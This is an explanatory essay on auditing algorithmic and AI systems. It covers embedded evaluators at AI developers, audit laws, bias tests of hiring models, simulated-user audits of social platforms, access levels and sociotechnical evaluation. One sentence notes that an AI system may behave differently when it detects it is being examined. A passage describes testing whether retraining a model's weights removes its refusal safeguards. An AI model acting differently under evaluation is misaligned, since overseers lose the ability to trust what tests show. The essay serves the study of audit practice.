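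METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction powers, and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers of the HireVue press release had nothing like this. Readers of METR's report still cannot check its reasoning, however. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have read it differently.

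When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the arrangement in September, he ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Critics still expected trouble over redactions. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that they would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The November report does not settle the matter. Withholding information from rival developers protects Anthropic's business but may also serve the slower pace of development that Amodei has called for.

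Edwards also called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks and come to see employees as friends. The research on supplier audits makes this fear reasonable. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' conflict-of-interest rules.

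Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission to do this kind of work. Some groups depend less on their relationships with developers. In the discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research organisation Redwood wrote that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence.

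Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to corporate clients, so the research on auditors who sell other services is relevant here.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Using four assessors makes OpenAI less able to rely on one friendly opinion. METR now assesses two competitors, either of which can end its access.

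### State laws and the White House Accord

A legal duty to admit auditors would remove some of this dependence. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises relevant measures that three US states passed in 2026. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised lawmakers on some of these measures.

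Illinois went furthest with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires developers of frontier models to have an independent third-party audit every year and sets rules on access, record-keeping and publication of the results. A developer in Illinois therefore cannot decide to stop having audits, but it may still be able to replace an auditor it dislikes, as X did under the Digital Services Act.

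Two California measures address the auditors themselves. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organisations", the US policy term for outside bodies that check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. If the state defined an audit to include uninvited work, the ban could apply to a journalist or a tenants' group that tests a benefits tool, and such auditors often have the fewest conflicts of interest. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing and recommend a law.

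The federal government has preferred a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
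- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The last layer improves on an audit that goes only to the managers who commissioned it. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

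Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, independent quality reviews, and reports that state what the assessor left out. She heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would profit from some of these rules. But the omissions are real, and the HireVue case shows how a company can use them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, values outside assessment "when implemented in appropriate contexts". It says the right mix of internal and external work depends on factors such as the developer's in-house expertise, which leaves a great deal to the developer's judgement.

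The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* offers a stricter test of these arrangements. To be effective, an assessment has to address the most consequential ways AI creates risk, cover the harms that most affect people, and protect those people more than it protects AI companies. The Illinois law and the accord do best on the first condition, because they focus on catastrophic risks and dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks, but they do much less for the second. An auditor who checks a developer's safeguards against biological weapons has no reason to ask how a city uses the model to rank benefit claims, or why families with two surnames keep losing their payments.

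## What auditors can test from outside, and what deeper access adds

Uninvited auditors usually cannot read a system's code, its training data or the minutes of the meeting where it was approved. They can still test the system with inputs they design, or collect what it shows to people. Either approach can expose a fault that the operator missed, but some questions can be answered only with access to the system's internals or the company's files.

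### Matched pairs that differ in one trait

The matched-pair tests that civil-rights auditors used on landlords also work on software. The auditor submits two inputs that are identical except for one trait, such as an applicant's name, and compares the results. The method suits language models because they can quickly score thousands of invented applications without wasting recruiters' time.

For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a CV and a recorded interview. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job description, the CV and a transcript of the interview, and asked it to summarise each applicant's qualifications and give scores from 1 to 5, including an overall hiring recommendation.

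The researchers first calculated impact ratios, as New York's hiring law requires. When only a score of 5 counted as selection, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. When a 4 was enough, it favoured White applicants, and when a 3 was enough, it selected the groups at nearly equal rates. The estimates at the higher cut-offs were imprecise. Even precise ratios could not have shown whether the model was biased or the groups had different qualifications.

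To separate these explanations, the researchers wrote eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, for a total of 6,408 applications. They changed the name, title and pronouns, using names from North Carolina's voter file that strongly suggested a particular race and gender. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random. As a check, they asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended ones.

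Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then scored the applications. The researchers used a regression to estimate how much race and gender changed the score. The eight versions of each application have the same strengths, so differences in quality cancel out. The researchers accounted for the grouping of versions by application when they calculated the uncertainty. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants moderately higher than White ones, with smaller gaps for Mistral's models.

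These gaps were small. Gaebler and colleagues plot them, with 95% confidence intervals, on a scale from about −0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.75 points, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.075 points, equivalent to giving one extra point to 3 of every 40 applicants. A gap of that size matters mainly to applicants near the cut-off.

The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. They ran these checks only on GPT-3.5. The journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the gaps come from post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, partly to correct bias. The researchers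 have not confirmed this. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, the later work covered 11 models, and the differences were often only a few percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model read 24,024 pairs of short profiles, written for about 6,000 real job adverts, and answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview. The profiles in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively White.

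Only pairs in which the two applicants got different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5 accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs (95% confidence interval 1.82% to 2.43%). None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 percentage points, although two of these results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

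Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority applicants, while Gao and colleagues found that it favoured men and White applicants. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation consists of GPT-3.5 alone. One study used long applications for teaching jobs and the other used short profiles for entry-level jobs, and they may also have tested different versions of the model. A result for a model is therefore weak evidence about an employer's product that uses it. An auditor would have to test the product itself, with the employer's instructions and applicants, which outsiders can seldom do.

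A matched-pair test can also miss discrimination that does not depend on the trait the auditor changed. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity from the original applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and software could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what remained. A system that gives names no weight could still penalise a dialect or type of job common in one group.

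An auditor could use this method to test for the surname fault in the earlier housing-benefit example by submitting the same claim for "Ana García" and "Ana García López", but would need a test version of the tool and suitable records, which only the city or the vendor can provide. The fault arises when the tool looks for the claimant in payroll records, and an invented claimant has none. Submitting invented claims to a working benefits office might also be fraud.

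### Simulated users

A social media feed is harder to test in pairs because it responds to everything the user has done before. Auditors therefore create accounts, often called "sock puppets", that behave like people, and record what the platform shows each account.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, during and after the US presidential election. They used census and survey data to write 14 personas, each with an age, gender, location, education and political outlook, and assigned 80 accounts to each. Acting as the persona, the language model GPT-4o read every post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

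Each account was scheduled for eight sessions a day, each lasting about ten minutes. Four were on the "For You" feed, where X's algorithm selects the posts, and four were on the "Following" feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The researchers recorded over 200,000 post views and used software to classify the posts' content.

| Type of post | Share of the Following feed | Relative change in the For You feed | 95% confidence interval |
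|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +9.1% to +19.8% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +15.8% to +31.9% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −14.6% to +2.1% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +14.4% to +69.7% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +23.7% to +41.6% |

The changes are relative, so toxic posts rose on average from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. They increased by 80% for left-leaning personas but did not change significantly for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts increased for both groups.

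The researchers also tested whether X responded to personal details. For each persona, 20 accounts displayed the persona's own details, and three other groups of 20 each changed one detail, either age, gender or location. GPT-4o followed the same instructions for all 80 accounts, so a systematic difference between the groups would come from X's response to the changed detail. On average across the personas, no effect remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests also suggested that the same detail could change the feed in opposite directions for different personas. Morosini and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory because 20 accounts is a small group.

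A smaller audit examined compliance with the Digital Services Act's ban on showing minors advertising based on profiling, which accountancy firms had mostly checked on paper. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created pairs of TikTok accounts, with one user aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both users in a pair had the same interest, either beauty, fitness or gaming. Over ten days in December 2025, TikTok showed the accounts 7,095 videos, and software identified 1,346 of them as advertising.

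The adverts that TikTok sells showed no consistent sign of profiling minors, but promotional videos by influencers and brands did. For the minor interested in beauty, 136 of 148 such videos (92%) were about beauty, compared with 5 of 89 (6%) for the other two minors. Most of the promotional videos lacked the label that TikTok requires. They are outside the Act's definition of an advertisement because nobody pays the platform to promote them. TikTok therefore appeared to comply with the ban, and a conformity auditor could have finished without examining these videos.

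The study had only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it could not measure how much two identical accounts would differ. Its significance tests also treated videos in the same feed as independent. These weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain a gap of 86 percentage points.

### Scraping and donated data

Both platform audits depended on scraping, or using a program to copy what a website displays. The auditor decides which pages to load and when, extracts the relevant items and stores them with the time and the account's settings. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube, shows how much care the settings need. Its automated browsers ran on machines in Kyrgyzstan, with Kyrgyz as the preferred language, and collected recommendations from the home page, search results, autoplay and the sidebar. The researchers used each simulated viewer only once so that one test's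 viewing history could not affect the next.

Scraping preserves evidence that may later disappear. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what simulated users had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' official research interfaces returned. The simulated TikTok accounts stopped running in November 2024, and the researchers queried the interfaces between March and June 2025. Posts that users or moderators had removed in the meantime would be missing from the official data. A scraper would have kept them, but auditors cannot use scraped data to determine how many real people saw a post or why the platform chose to show it.

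Real users can fill part of this gap by donating their data. A volunteer installs a browser extension that records their feed, or asks a company for a copy of their personal data, as the Uber drivers did. The auditors then remove information about other people, work out what each field means and combine the records. Diakopoulos considers donated data better evidence than data from simulated users because it shows what happened to real people, which also makes it harder for a company to dismiss.

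However, donated data give the auditor less control than simulated users do. Suppose 200 men and 200 women donate the job adverts they saw, and 16% of the men's adverts and 12% of the women's are for management posts. The platform may be responding to gender, or the men and women may have searched for different jobs. Volunteers may also differ from other users. With simulated users, the auditor can make the searches identical and change only the gender, but simulated users don't behave like real people. For example, each of the TikTok accounts had a single interest, unlike any real teenager.

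Language models make controlled tests more realistic, because an agent that reads each post behaves more naturally than a script that likes every fifth one. But Morosini and colleagues still told their agents to react to at least one post in five, and all the accounts were new. Any quirk of GPT-4o applies equally to accounts with the same persona, so it should not distort comparisons between them. It could distort how much amplification they measured, so the 39% figure for toxic posts is not an estimate for the average user of X. An auditor with enough money could use donated data to find a disparity and simulated users to look for its cause.

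### Which claims each level of access can support

Auditors have black-box access when they can choose the inputs and see the outputs but not the workings in between. Scrapers and data donors often have less access, because they see outputs without controlling the inputs. Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Black-box access protects the company's code, costs relatively little and allows tests before release, and the same test still works after the vendor rebuilds the model. It also provides direct evidence of how the system behaves.

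They propose treating an audit as a statistical test of a starting assumption. Suppose the city lets an auditor run altered copies of real claims through a test version of the benefits tool. The auditor submits 400 pairs of claims, identical except for the number of surnames. In 18 pairs the tool flags only the claim with two surnames, in 6 it flags only the claim with one, and in the rest it treats both alike. If the number of surnames made no difference, each of the 24 mismatches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.3% of the time.

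Whether this proves anything depends on the rule. If the rule sets a presumption that the tool is fair and allows a 5% risk of a false alarm, the auditor has enough evidence and the vendor must respond. If the rule allows only a 1% risk, the auditor needs more evidence. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption to a legal presumption because it determines which side has the burden of proof. The law should set the acceptable risk before the test, because an auditor who tests 20 traits at the 5% level can expect one false alarm even if the tool is fair.

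Black-box tests are much better at finding a fault than at showing that none exists. If an auditor submits 1,000 random claims and sees no errors, the true error rate could still be 0.3%, because a tool with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time. With a 0.3% error rate, a tool that ranks 40,000 claims a year would make about 120 errors annually. Cen and Alur also accept that black-box tests cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

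Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. In Diakopoulos's summary of their position, white-box access covers a model's parameters, training procedures and source code, and "outside-the-box" access covers the surrounding records, such as the training data. The table shows roughly what each level of access can support.

| Access | Claims the auditor can support | What usually stays unknown |
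|---|---|---|
| Chosen inputs and their outputs (black-box) | The system treats these cases differently; a vendor's accuracy claim fails on these cases | The cause, and how the system handles cases nobody tested |
| Some extra signals, such as the probability of each answer (grey-box) | How close a decision was, and whether a trait shifted it without changing the answer | Which part of the system caused the shift |
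| Parameters and code (white-box) | Which component produces an effect; whether someone can strip out a safeguard | Whether the company uses the same version and settings |
| Training data, design documents, internal tests (outside-the-box) | Why the company chose an objective, and which harms it knew about | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

White-box access matters most when the auditor has to consider what a determined attacker could do. Diakopoulos gives the example of a language model that refuses dangerous requests. An auditor with the model's weights (its learned parameters) can retrain it slightly and check whether it still refuses. If anyone can download the weights, this is the test that matters, because users can retrain the model too.

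For many social harms, however, the records surrounding a system are more useful than its internals. Obermeyer and colleagues needed medical records, but not the code, to expose the bias in the health-care software. Documents can also be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox*, by Solarova and colleagues, cites a study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos.

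Cen and Alur think that full access is often unnecessary, because an auditor with hundreds of systems to check cannot study each one's design. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position if the access an auditor needs depends on the claim being tested. An auditor can use black-box tests alone to check whether a hiring tool treats names equally, but needs much more access to check a claim that nobody can make a model help with a weapon. At any level of access, an AI system may behave differently when it detects that someone is examining it.

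### What X's published code shows

X published much of its recommendation code in 2023 and a large update in September 2025. Elon Musk, the company's owner, said in 2023 that outsiders would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (November 2026) audited the code to test how far the 2025 release lets outsiders do this. Such audits are rare. Only one of 176 auditing studies in a recent review had examined source code, and it was about news apps.

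The release contains about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer started with the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it. They ignored components that the current system never calls. When they reached something X had not published, they recorded a "dead-end". They used Anthropic's Claude models to help trace references and checked every claim about the code themselves.

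The code makes the basic procedure clear. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts and drops those older than 48 hours. A model then predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, such as liking or replying. The base score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each *w* is the weight X gives to it. By default, the system then multiplies the score by 0.75 if the post is a reply and by 0.75 again if the user does not follow the author, so a reply from an author the user does not follow keeps about 56% of its original score.

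The release includes neither the ranking model nor the real weights. All 30 weights default to zero, so X must set the actual values elsewhere. An auditor who knows the formula but not the weights cannot tell which post users will see first. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has 4% and 3%. If likes and replies count equally, the first post scores higher, 0.11 to 0.07. A document from the 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like, and with those weights the second post scores higher, 0.85 to 0.37.

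Several of the 13 dead-ends that Bekavac and Mayer found involve Grok, X's language model. When this part of the system is on, Grok labels posts as spam, low quality or politically left or right, but the instructions and definitions it uses are not public. A comment in the code states that the political label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts it. But the code can count how many left- and right-leaning posts each user sees. This logging is off by default, and outsiders cannot tell whether X has turned it on or what X does with the results.

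The code also leaves open how a paid subscription affects ranking. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by four when ranking them for followers and by two for everyone else. The current system no longer uses these multipliers, but its ranking model still receives the author's subscription status. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to run a matched-pair test inside the system, scoring matched posts with the status switched on and off.

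They also found leftover code from 2023 that refers to 36 missing settings. If they had not checked whether the current system uses this code, they would have reported dead ends in mechanisms that X no longer runs. Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. The audit also did not cover the rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

The release lacks the weights, and its code dates from a year after Morosini's experiment, so auditors cannot use it to explain why the simulated users saw more right-leaning posts. Bekavac and Mayer see the two kinds of audit as complementary, because testing outputs can show that a risk exists and examining code can help locate its source. For now, the most useful result of their work is a precise list of what to request from X.

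### The legal position of uninvited auditors

Platforms' terms of service commonly forbid fake accounts and unauthorised scraping, so an auditor who uses either risks suspension and may also face a lawsuit. Morosini and colleagues tried to avoid suspension by adding human-like delays and connecting each account from a suitable location.

In the United States, researchers once feared prosecution too. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court held in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the main federal computer-crime law. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract, so Morosini and colleagues read too much into the case when they cite it as allowing researchers to break platforms' terms. They did take the sensible precaution of having a law clinic review their plans.

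Data donation does not remove the risk. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political adverts that volunteers had shared through a browser extension. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraped posts to report on hate speech. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. A small organisation might still avoid the subject for fear of having to defend a similar lawsuit.

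A legal safe harbour would protect auditors who act in good faith. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and other AI researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules on privacy and on reporting faults, and not to suspend their accounts. Independent reviewers could help decide who qualifies, so that a company could not exclude its critics. But the promises would be voluntary, and a company with something to hide could decline to make them, so auditors of hiring or benefits software would probably need a law to protect them.

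The EU has gone further by requiring the largest platforms, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, to give researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, access to publicly visible data for studying systemic risks. Solarova and colleagues argue that this entitled them to break TikTok's terms by using automated accounts. The European Commission has supported researchers on scraping by objecting to X's ban on it. Whether Article 40 permits fake accounts is less certain, because it does not mention them.

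Researchers can also apply for data that is not public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they need the data and can protect it. A national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator, assesses the application and sends the request to the platform. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, and it must propose an alternative if it does so. This procedure has operated since October 2025.

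The law does not define "data". According to *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), platforms have used this gap to offer predefined datasets that are anonymous and aggregated. Such a dataset might show how many minors saw a promotional video but not the sequence of videos that led one of them to it. Bekavac and Mayer point out that Article 40 does not exclude source code, but it does not mention it either, so someone will have to request code to find out whether it is covered. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that the researcher Katrin Weller judged Article 40 helpful but imperfect at a conference in September 2026.

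Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one over researchers' access to data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Researchers may therefore wait until January 2027 for access that the Act already required.

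The Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine because the Act has no category for chatbots, so researchers may have to argue over how much of it they can study. Article 40 does not cover hiring software or a city's benefits tool. Auditors of those systems have to rely on public records requests, as Gaebler and colleagues did, or on people's rights to their own data.

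### Companies' reasons for limiting access

Companies have some good reasons to keep auditors out. If X published the exact rules of its spam filter, spammers would use them to avoid it. A stolen copy of a language model's weights would let anyone remove its safeguards. Training data and user logs contain personal information that privacy law protects, and a ranking formula may be valuable to competitors. Bekavac and Mayer accept that such concerns explain many of X's omissions, but add that outsiders cannot check whether any particular omission is justified.

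These objections apply mostly to publication, and they are weaker against giving a small number of auditors access under agreed conditions. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. An auditor could test a model through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the company's premises. A contract could make the auditor liable for leaks but leave them free to publish their conclusions. The assessors now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI work under broadly similar terms, although the companies decide what to redact. Under Article 40, the platform can object to a request, but the regulator decides.

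Auditors can also protect privacy by limiting the data they receive, as the researchers who studied Uber drivers' pay did. Morosini and colleagues suggest that regulators audit feeds with standard sets of simulated users, which would need no real person's data.

The city could arrange something similar for its benefits tool when it negotiates the contract. The vendor would install a test copy on the city's computers, and an auditor would run altered versions of past claims through it, along with the matching payroll records. The auditor could then test how the tool handles claims from people with two surnames, without personal data leaving the city or the vendor having to reveal its code.

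## Studying a system in the setting where it is used

An auditor with a test copy of the housing-benefit tool could see how it ranks claims from people with two surnames, but not whether caseworkers trust the ranking more than their own judgement, or what a family does when its rent money stops. Finding that out requires studying the software together with the people who use it and the institution around them, which researchers call sociotechnical evaluation.

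### Three layers of evaluation

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, divide safety evaluation into three layers. They focus mainly on systems that generate text, images or sound.

The *capability* layer covers what the system produces, along with components such as its training data and filters. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works better for some of them than others. The *systemic impact* layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

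The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers who handled hazardous materials in closed processes could examine each part for ways it might fail and add up the results. That method fails when people and software interact freely, because harm can arise from the interaction even if every part works as designed.

Researchers can work on all three layers at once, since the layers are not stages. Weidinger and colleagues collected the existing evaluations in October 2023 and found that most tested capabilities and few examined users or wider effects. Even the better-covered subjects had gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how systems misrepresent or demean groups of people, 17% dealt with stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, while age, religion, disability and social class got little attention. These numbers will have changed in the three years since the survey.

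### False medical advice at each layer

Suppose a man with a sudden, severe headache asks a chatbot whether he needs to go to hospital.

At the capability layer, the auditor measures how often the chatbot's answers are wrong. Doctors write cases and agree on the correct advice for each. The auditor counts the wrong answers and, separately, the dangerous ones, then repeats the test in other languages.

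At the human interaction layer, the auditor measures what people decide to do after using the chatbot. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported such an experiment in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Each person had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three publicly available language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use at home.

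When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the group without an assigned model. Users often left out important symptoms and did not always use correct suggestions. Neither tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

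Random assignment makes this good evidence that these models did not help people with these scenarios. But the participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages do not apply to current chatbots. Even so, a high score at the first layer does not guarantee a good result at the second.

At the systemic layer, the auditor measures what happens to patients and health services as a whole. Hospital records could show whether more people arrive too late for simple treatment or make needless emergency visits. Surveys could show whether people still trust their doctors. To separate the chatbot's effect from other changes, the auditor could compare regions where people began using it at different times.

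Some harms are visible only at this scale. If bad advice leads one user in 1,000 to put off urgent care, an experiment with 1,000 users would produce about one case, which nobody could distinguish from chance. A service with five million users would produce about 5,000 cases. Weidinger and colleagues accept that systemic effects are hard to isolate and may not be known until after release. They suggest relying on forecasts and evidence from comparable technologies until then.

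### From a vague concept to a measurement

An auditor at any layer may have to measure something with no natural unit, such as harm, trust or dignity. Social scientists have measured disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology for over fifty years. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate generative AI should learn from social scientists. They describe four levels, using the example of measuring how much a system's output demeans social groups.

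1. **The background concept** is everything that people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
2. **The agreed definition**, which they call the "systematized concept", narrows this down. The researchers might choose three groups: women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might then list the patterns that count, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease, and decide to add up the occurrences.
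3. **The instrument** is the practical means of counting. It could be a team of trained readers with written guidelines, or software that classifies text.
4. **The measurements** are the results of applying the instrument to a sample of outputs.

Suppose readers examine 500 outputs and find 12 comparisons to animals, five to objects and three to diseases. The total is 20, or four per 100 outputs. That rate would be the same whether one output contained all 20 comparisons or 20 outputs contained one each. A developer who wants to know how many users will see demeaning text should therefore count the outputs that contain at least one comparison.

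Wallach and colleagues want researchers to define what they are measuring before they build a tool to measure it, because many more people can help debate the definition than can assess the tool. A disabled person may have no way to judge classification software, but can point out that a definition of demeaning language leaves out the familiar habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". AI researchers often skip this step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotypes, give only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the paid workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation counted.

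Researchers have no perfect standard for judging measurements of a disputed concept, so they need several ways to check both the definition and the instrument. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity.

| Kind of validity | What the auditor could do | A fault this might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Ask a colleague whether the definition and the method look reasonable | The patterns leave out common slurs |
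| Content | Consult the groups concerned and inspect the scoring procedure | A software bug omits one pattern from the total |
| Convergent | Compare the results with those of a trusted instrument for the same concept | The two disagree about the same outputs |
| Discriminant | Compare the results with a measure of something different, such as hostility | The instrument mostly detects rudeness |
| Hypothesis | Test something already known, such as that demeaning text causes complaints | High-scoring outputs draw no more complaints than others |
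| Predictive | Use the scores to predict whether the user's request mentioned one of the groups | The scores predict nothing |
| Consequential | Consider what people will do with the results | A filter based on them blocks disabled people's writing about their own lives |

These checks would have been useful in earlier cases. When researchers compared health-care scores with chronic illness, they were in effect testing whether predicted cost was a valid measure of need. But two auditors could run all seven checks and still disagree about whether to use the result. Wallach and colleagues admit that there is no definitive answer to how valid a measure must be, though they want stronger evidence when the stakes are high.

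### An experiment that changed what people saw

Advertising companies collect a lot of personal data on the premise that people respond better to adverts chosen for them. To test this, an auditor has to change the adverts people see, which normally only the companies can do. In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) got around this by changing the adverts inside people's own web browsers.

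The researchers paid adults in the United States to install a browser extension. In the first week, the extension only recorded the adverts that appeared. The researchers had paired the participants at random, and in the second week the extension replaced each person's adverts with ones meant for their partner, so the adverts they saw were still realistic. Participants completed a survey after each week. Of the 402 people who joined, 244 finished.

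On a seven-point scale, average interest in the adverts fell from 3.89 in the first week to 2.74 in the second, and the feeling of being represented by them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. Personalised adverts scored higher on both measures, although average interest in them was still slightly below the neutral score of 4. Interest fell by about 1.3 points among women and non-binary people and 0.9 among men, so a ban on targeting might affect some groups more than others.

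Lam and colleagues also found that people seemed to get used to their partner's adverts. Participants' interest in these adverts was about 17% higher in the second survey than in the first, which they took before seeing the adverts in their browsers. The researchers infer that much of the benefit of targeting may come from repetition, which casts doubt on the need for so much personal data.

The evidence for this second finding is weaker. Everyone swapped adverts in the same week, so no group kept its own adverts for comparison. In the researchers' overall statistical model, which combined both kinds of advert, the change of week had a significant effect only on whether people recognised adverts, not on their interest. Combining the two kinds could have hidden a rise in interest for one of them, but another study would need to confirm the result.

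The main finding about cause is more secure. Even in the first survey, participants preferred adverts meant for them to adverts meant for a randomly chosen partner, so the passing of time cannot explain the whole difference. The study included over 500,000 adverts, but it lasted only two weeks. It also covered only Chrome on laptops and desktop computers, so participants probably continued to see their own adverts on their phones. The study provides little evidence about sales, because the 244 participants clicked on just 123 adverts.

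Making such a study more general can quickly make it unmanageable. *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021) gives the example of Devah Pager's early research on hiring, which used male testers and varied only the applicant's race and criminal record. That required four combinations. Adding gender would have made eight, and also adding three levels of education would have made 24. Pager's study established discrimination among male applicants, but other audits were needed to establish discrimination against women.

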